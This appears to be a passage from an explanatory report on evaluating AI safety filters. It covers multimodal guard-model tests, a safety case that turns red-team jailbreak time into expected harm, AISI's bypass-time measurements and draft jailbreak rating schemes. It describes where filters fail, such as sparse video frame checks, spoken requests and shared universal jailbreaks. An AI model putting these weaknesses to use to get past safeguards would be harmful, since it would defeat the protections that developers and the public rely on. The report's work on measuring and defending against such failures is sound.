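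A video filter that checks one frame every ten seconds has an 80% chance of missing a two-second scene completely, however well it classifies single frames. Checking more frames lowers that chance but adds false alarms, as extra checks did for erase-and-check. A filter that checks 60 frames, with a 0.5% false-alarm rate for each, would wrongly block 26% of harmless videos if its errors were independent. A frame-by-frame filter can also miss harm that depends on the order of events. If the label on a bottle is visible only at the start of a video and someone drinks from it later, no single frame shows the danger.

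### Testing guard models in more than one modality

A guard model is a model trained to act as a safety filter, and several developers now offer versions that accept images. Filters that share a name can be separate models. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, has separate text and image models, so the results given earlier for each don't show how well a filter transfers from text to images.

*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to a comparison. It contains more than 30,000 samples, some text-only and some with text and images, from conversations in which the risk builds gradually or the context changes partway through. Five current guardrails prevented some failures but not all. That is a reason not to rely on a guardrail alone in long conversations, but a developer would need a miss rate for each guardrail and modality to derive an upper bound.

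MLCommons has no jailbreak tests for audio or video. In May 2026, MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* listed tests only for text and for text with images, both in English. The benchmark therefore can't be used to measure the resilience gap of an audio or video system, and the text figures are not a substitute.

A developer can measure transfer directly by presenting the same harmful requests in both modalities. Suppose a filter receives 500 requests, first typed and then spoken, and misses 10 of the typed ones and 40 of the spoken ones. If the requests are independent, the upper bounds on the miss rate are 3.4% for typing and about 10% for speech. Pairing the requests also shows how many got through in only one modality. If 34 got through only as speech and 4 only as text, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

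The developer can then give the filter a correct transcript of each of the 34 recordings. If the filter blocks the transcript, the automatic transcription lost information the filter needed. If the filter misses the transcript too, it probably depends on the exact wording of the written request, which speakers rarely repeat word for word. The recordings should come from many speakers, since one person's accent could cause the same error in all 500.

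For images, the test has to include requests that are harmful only when the text and image are combined. These have no typed equivalent unless someone describes the picture in words. The developer should report results on these requests separately, because good results on pictures of printed requests could hide a complete failure on cases like the bleach bottle.

For video, each trial should be a clip rather than a frame, because frames in a clip are at least as closely related as prompts built from one template. If a filter catches all of 3,000 harmful frames from ten clips, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 26%. Treating each frame as a trial would wrongly put the bound at 0.1%.

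## A safety case that turns bypass effort into expected harm

Bypass rates and jailbreak counts help compare filters, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm to expect with the filters in place. To estimate this, Clymer and colleagues convert the hours spent evading safeguards into expected harm. Their calculation is part of an example safety case for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough to operate in a given setting.

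### Measuring the effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents one path to large-scale harm. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't tune the filters to them. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. Each answer they submit gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards). A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests the model had fulfilled after each hour of work.

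The red team includes hired contractors and members of the public in a bug bounty. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and they own no shares in the company. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest. Without such incentives, testers might get few requests fulfilled only because they had lost interest.

The developer measures account bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when the system would have banned them and adds the time needed to replace the account to their total. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust this estimate for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a red-teamer fulfils ten requests in 40 hours and would have lost three accounts,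 and each account takes 20 hours to replace, the curve shows ten requests at 100 hours.

The test also has to adjust when patches arrive. The hypothetical developer retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, but a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request on the list in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice can't use more than three answers a day, so in the test a patch arrives after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. When jailbreaks are rare, the developer can also make several variants of each one and give them to different red-teamers to test how well the patches work.

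The three-answer limit is doubtful because an attacker who expects a jailbreak to stop working tomorrow has good reason to ask everything today and save the answers. Novices may not yet know what they'll need in the sixth week, which would limit how much they can stockpile, but the developer would need evidence of that.

### Converting time into harm

The expected harm per year from this kind of attack is

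R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt

The symbols mean:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.
- D is the expected damage per successful attempt.
- t is the time an attacker puts into an attempt.
- f(t) describes how attempts are distributed over different values of t.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds.

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer needs three versions of p(t), which are p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post with the safeguards in place. Experts estimate the first two, partly from tests of what the unguarded model can do. The third comes from the red team's curves:

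p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker has had fulfilled, and Q is the number a novice makes per unit of time with an unguarded assistant, so without safeguards the attacker reaches request r after time r/Q. E(r) is the extra time it takes to evade the safeguards for those r requests. If an attacker would have a 1% chance of success after one month without safeguards, and evading them adds two months, the chance reaches 1% after three months.

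The harm added by the assistant is R with p_post minus R with p_none. In the equation for risk without the assistant, the paper prints p_pre instead of p_none. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the paper defines p_none but never uses it in an equation. As printed, the equation would give a negative added harm whenever the safeguards work.

An invented example has three kinds of attacker, so the integral becomes a weighted average. Evading the safeguards takes each of them two months.

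| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with unguarded help | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 6 months | 10% | 2% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Weighted average | | 0.35% | 3.1% | 0.97% |

Attackers with one month run out of time before they get any help. Attackers with three months have one useful month, which gives them a 1% chance of success. Attackers with six months have four useful months, and linear interpolation between 5% at three useful months and 10% at six gives them a 6.7% chance.

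An unguarded assistant adds 2.75 percentage points to the average chance of success, and a guarded one adds about 0.62 points. The safeguards remove 78% of the added harm whatever the values of a and D, but those values determine whether the remaining harm is acceptable. With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage per success, the added harm falls from $275 million to about $62 million a year. A developer with a limit of $100 million a year could release the model in that case, but not if there were twenty attempts a year, because the added harm would be about $123 million.

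### Why the average delay isn't enough

The two-month delay is an estimate from a sample, so a bound on risk needs a lower bound on bypass time. If ten red-teamers took two months on average, with a standard deviation of one month, the 95% lower confidence bound on the average is about 1.4 months. Using 1.4 months in the model raises the added success from 0.62 to about 1.06 points and the added harm to $106 million, which is over the limit.

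The added success depends on the spread of bypass times as well as their average. Suppose half of the attackers get through at once and half need four months, so the average is still two months. The first half succeed as often as they would with an unguarded assistant. In the second half, only the six-month attackers do better than they would have without the assistant. The added success is about 1.4 points, more than twice the figure for a uniform two-month delay. Clymer and colleagues allow for this spread by defining E(r) as a random variable. The developer should calculate success for each possible delay and then average the results, because averaging the delays first hides the attackers who get through quickly.

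A shared universal jailbreak is worse still, because once somebody posts it, E(r) falls almost to zero for everyone who reads it. The added success then returns to 2.75 points, about 4.5 times the guarded figure, even though the red team's measurements were correct.

The relevant time is then how long it takes for the first person to find and share a jailbreak. If 100 people search independently, each finding a jailbreak at a constant rate and taking two months on average, the first will find one after about 15 hours on average. That person doesn't have to intend any harm. Attackers can also buy a jailbreak, so the hypothetical developer buys them from black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. A novice in this safety case has up to $30,000, which is more than the $14,000 floor that *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives for a first jailbreak of its two strongest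 models.

### The claims and the six assumptions

The developer's overall claim is that the assistant doesn't add more expected harm than a stated threshold. Clymer and colleagues support it with three claims:

- The assistant can add that much harm only by helping novices along the path under study.
- As long as the developer keeps the safeguards and follows its procedures, the added harm through that path stays below the threshold.
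- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

To support the second claim, the developer has to show that its tests and model do not understate the risk, that the estimate for the coming month is below the threshold, and that it can correct a problem within a month. The tests must also use representative requests, the safeguards tested must be no stronger than those in the released product, and the generator must behave the same way in the tests as it will in use.

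The quality of the evidence varies. The developer can support the claim that red-teamers are more able than novices by citing the red-teamers' credentials, pay and access. But the only evidence listed for the assumptions and input values of the uplift model, which converts delay into harm, is expert assessment. An outside reviewer should therefore look hardest at a, D and the success curves.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk.

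| Assumption | How it could understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Novices need at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. | Some kinds of attack take hours. |
| A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly. | News of a jailbreak could attract more people. |
| Attempts are independent. | One attacker's jailbreak can help the others. |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. | It could also increase the damage from each success. |
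| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. | They could skip what the filters block and ask for something nearly as useful. |
| Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more. | They could save up answers while a jailbreak works. |

The independence assumption matters less than it may seem, because two attackers who always succeed or fail together cause the same expected harm as two independent attackers with the same chances of success. Sharing between attackers is dangerous because it raises those chances.

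The fourth assumption could change the decision in the invented example. If the assistant also raised the damage per success from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, the expected harm with safeguards would be $145 million. Subtracting the $35 million expected without the assistant leaves $110 million, which is over the limit. A developer could allow for this by using a higher D for attackers who use the assistant.

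### A month to respond

The hypothetical developer's red team keeps looking for jailbreaks after release. If the risk estimate rises towards the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily and then checked it with a simulation. In the simulation, attempts begin at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Each attacker then keeps their earlier progress and continues as fast as someone using a model without safeguards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response would have been fast enough.

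The same calculation works for the invented example. Each success counts at the end of the attempt, and the jailbreak becomes public at month 0.

| Months since the jailbreak | Added success per attempt | Added harm, annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 points | $62 million |
| 1 | 1.22 points | $122 million |
| 2 | 1.82 points | $182 million |
| 3 | 2.42 points | $242 million |
| 6 | 2.75 points | $275 million |

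The risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to use the help. But it passes $100 million after about 19 days, so a one-month response would be too slow here. With a limit of $150 million, the developer would have about six weeks. The three months in the published simulation also depend on its settings, so each developer would have to run the simulation with its own settings.

The published pseudo-code also seems to contain an error. After the jailbreak, it adds an attacker's earlier progress to a total chance of success that already includes it. The code would assign 6% to an attacker who had reached a 1% chance and then had enough unguarded help to reach 5%. If the plotted simulation used the same calculation, it overstated the risk, and the true warning time for those settings was longer than three months.

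However, the simulation can understate harm because it assumes that the number of attempts stays the same after the jailbreak appears. If publicity doubled the number of attempts, the added harm in the invented example would eventually reach about nine times its level with working safeguards.

The developer also has to notice the jailbreak before it can respond. If the risk takes three months to cross the threshold and a repair takes one, the developer has two months to notice. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need effective channels for reporting jailbreaks. Better channels would help the developer learn sooner about jailbreaks found by people who want to help, but not about one that a criminal group keeps secret. A repair also doesn't remove the answers that attackers have already saved.

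### Harm that needs few answers or little time

Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to justify when someone can do significant harm with a small number of requests. If a filter stops 99% of independent attempts, an attacker who needs one answer will get it after 100 tries on average, which takes less than two hours at a minute per try. At the same bypass rate, an attacker who needs 60 answers and has no reusable jailbreak will need about 100 hours.

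A separate problem is that a one-month response comes too late if a universal jailbreak lets a user cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open question.

Cyberattacks may be one of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections, and asked AI models to take administrative control of its research section. With its safeguards switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that it succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes.

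A model working at the median speed could finish about 20 such runs one after another in two weeks, the minimum time for an attempt, and more than 40 in a one-month response period. For an attack like this, a delay of a few hours would hardly reduce the chance of success for someone willing to spend a month.

The test doesn't show that a novice could do this to a real company. Zero Energy had no security staff responding to the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Help Net Security also notes that AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. And taking control of a network isn't in itself large-scale harm. But the result is a good reason not to assume that every serious cyberattack takes at least two weeks.

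Some subjects also have too many paths to harm for one list of requests to represent. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as malware tasks that closely resemble legitimate work. If red-teamers can't get help with those tasks, they probably can't get help with the others. The developer still has to show that the chosen tasks are the easier ones.

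### AISI's times to find a jailbreak

AISI has published the kind of measurements this model needs. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares two AI models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about ten minutes and the second in more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse, and adds that the team has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

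The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That description is too broad, because the figure compares two models in one subject. The team also broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes are the time it took to apply a known attack, while the seven hours probably include finding one.

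Bypass time varies almost as much between subjects and between companies. On a single model, Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, and Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' targeted investment in safeguards. A developer therefore can't rely on a delay measured on another company's model or in another subject.

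In the invented example, where a working month has 21 seven-hour days, a seven-hour delay sets each attacker back one working day and lowers the added success from 2.75 to about 2.68 points. Lowering it to 0.62 points takes a two-month delay, or 294 hours. The bound calculated earlier for Anthropic's newest classifier, one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, corresponds to a delay of almost four months, though sharing the jailbreak would remove that delay too.

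Novices may be far slower than AISI's specialists, and they would have to be 42 times slower for seven expert hours to become two months. They may be that slow, but the safety case uses skilled red-teamers so that their times can serve as a cautious estimate. A developer that multiplies those times by 42 needs evidence from actual novices. Without that evidence, it has to rely on bans, patching and other measures that add to the seven hours.

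Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. If the seven hours come from a single search, and jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate, the true average time to find one could be as low as 2.3 hours at 95% confidence. A published time would be more useful with the number of searches, the number of people involved and how long any failed searches lasted.

### The cost of caution

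Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They handle this uncertainty mainly by making conservative choices, but the effects of those choices multiply. In the invented example, doubling the best estimates of the number of attempts, the damage per success and the added chance of success raises the estimated added harm from $62 million to nearly $500 million. The developer would then hold back a model even though its best estimates put the added harm well below the limit.

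The paper acknowledges this danger, which it calls "crying wolf", and leaves reliable but less conservative estimates to future work. In the meantime, a developer can publish its best estimate beside the conservative one and show which inputs would change the decision, which gives outside experts specific claims to dispute. In the invented example, the decision changes if there are more than about 16 attempts a year or if the delay is shorter than about 1.5 months.

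The same calculation can show the value of measures outside the AI system. Better defences in society could lower D or the success curves. Halving the damage per success would halve the added harm, even with the same filters.

To use the method, a developer needs a limit on expected harm in units such as deaths or dollars per year. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes policies under which its member companies set capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached them, and add safeguards if it has. A developer can't compare a capability threshold directly with an estimate of expected harm, so the first step in Clymer and colleagues' method is to turn qualitative risk levels into numbers. Their parameter values are illustrative, so the simulation doesn't estimate the risk from any real product.

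### Rating individual jailbreaks

Developers who discover a jailbreak also need to decide how urgently to respond. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyberattacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the draft in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

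The draft gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the others measure likelihood.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
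| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, because it limits how far the other scores can move the result.

These scores correspond loosely to parts of the uplift model. Capability gain reflects the gap between success with the jailbreak and success with other tools. Ease of discovery affects E(r) for someone searching for the method, and ease of deployment affects it for someone who already has it. But the scores have no units, so a developer can't multiply them by a number of attempts to get expected harm.

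Anthropic had proposed a similar scale in July 2026, with five levels from informational to critical, each meant to be several times more serious than the last. Its draft also adds four scores together. Adding scores can reasonably replace multiplying likelihood by severity if each extra point represents a similar proportional increase in risk, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. Anthropic treats the total as a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

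Both drafts measure capability gain against the tools attackers already have, so a rating can fall over time. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. Just before then, the jailbreak would have given attackers a major gain. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak scores zero.

Ratings can also rise suddenly. A universal jailbreak that took months to find has a low score for ease of discovery, but the score rises to 3 once somebody posts the jailbreak online. A developer that plans its response around the first rating could lose most of its warning time in a day, so it should also calculate the rating the jailbreak would have if it became public.
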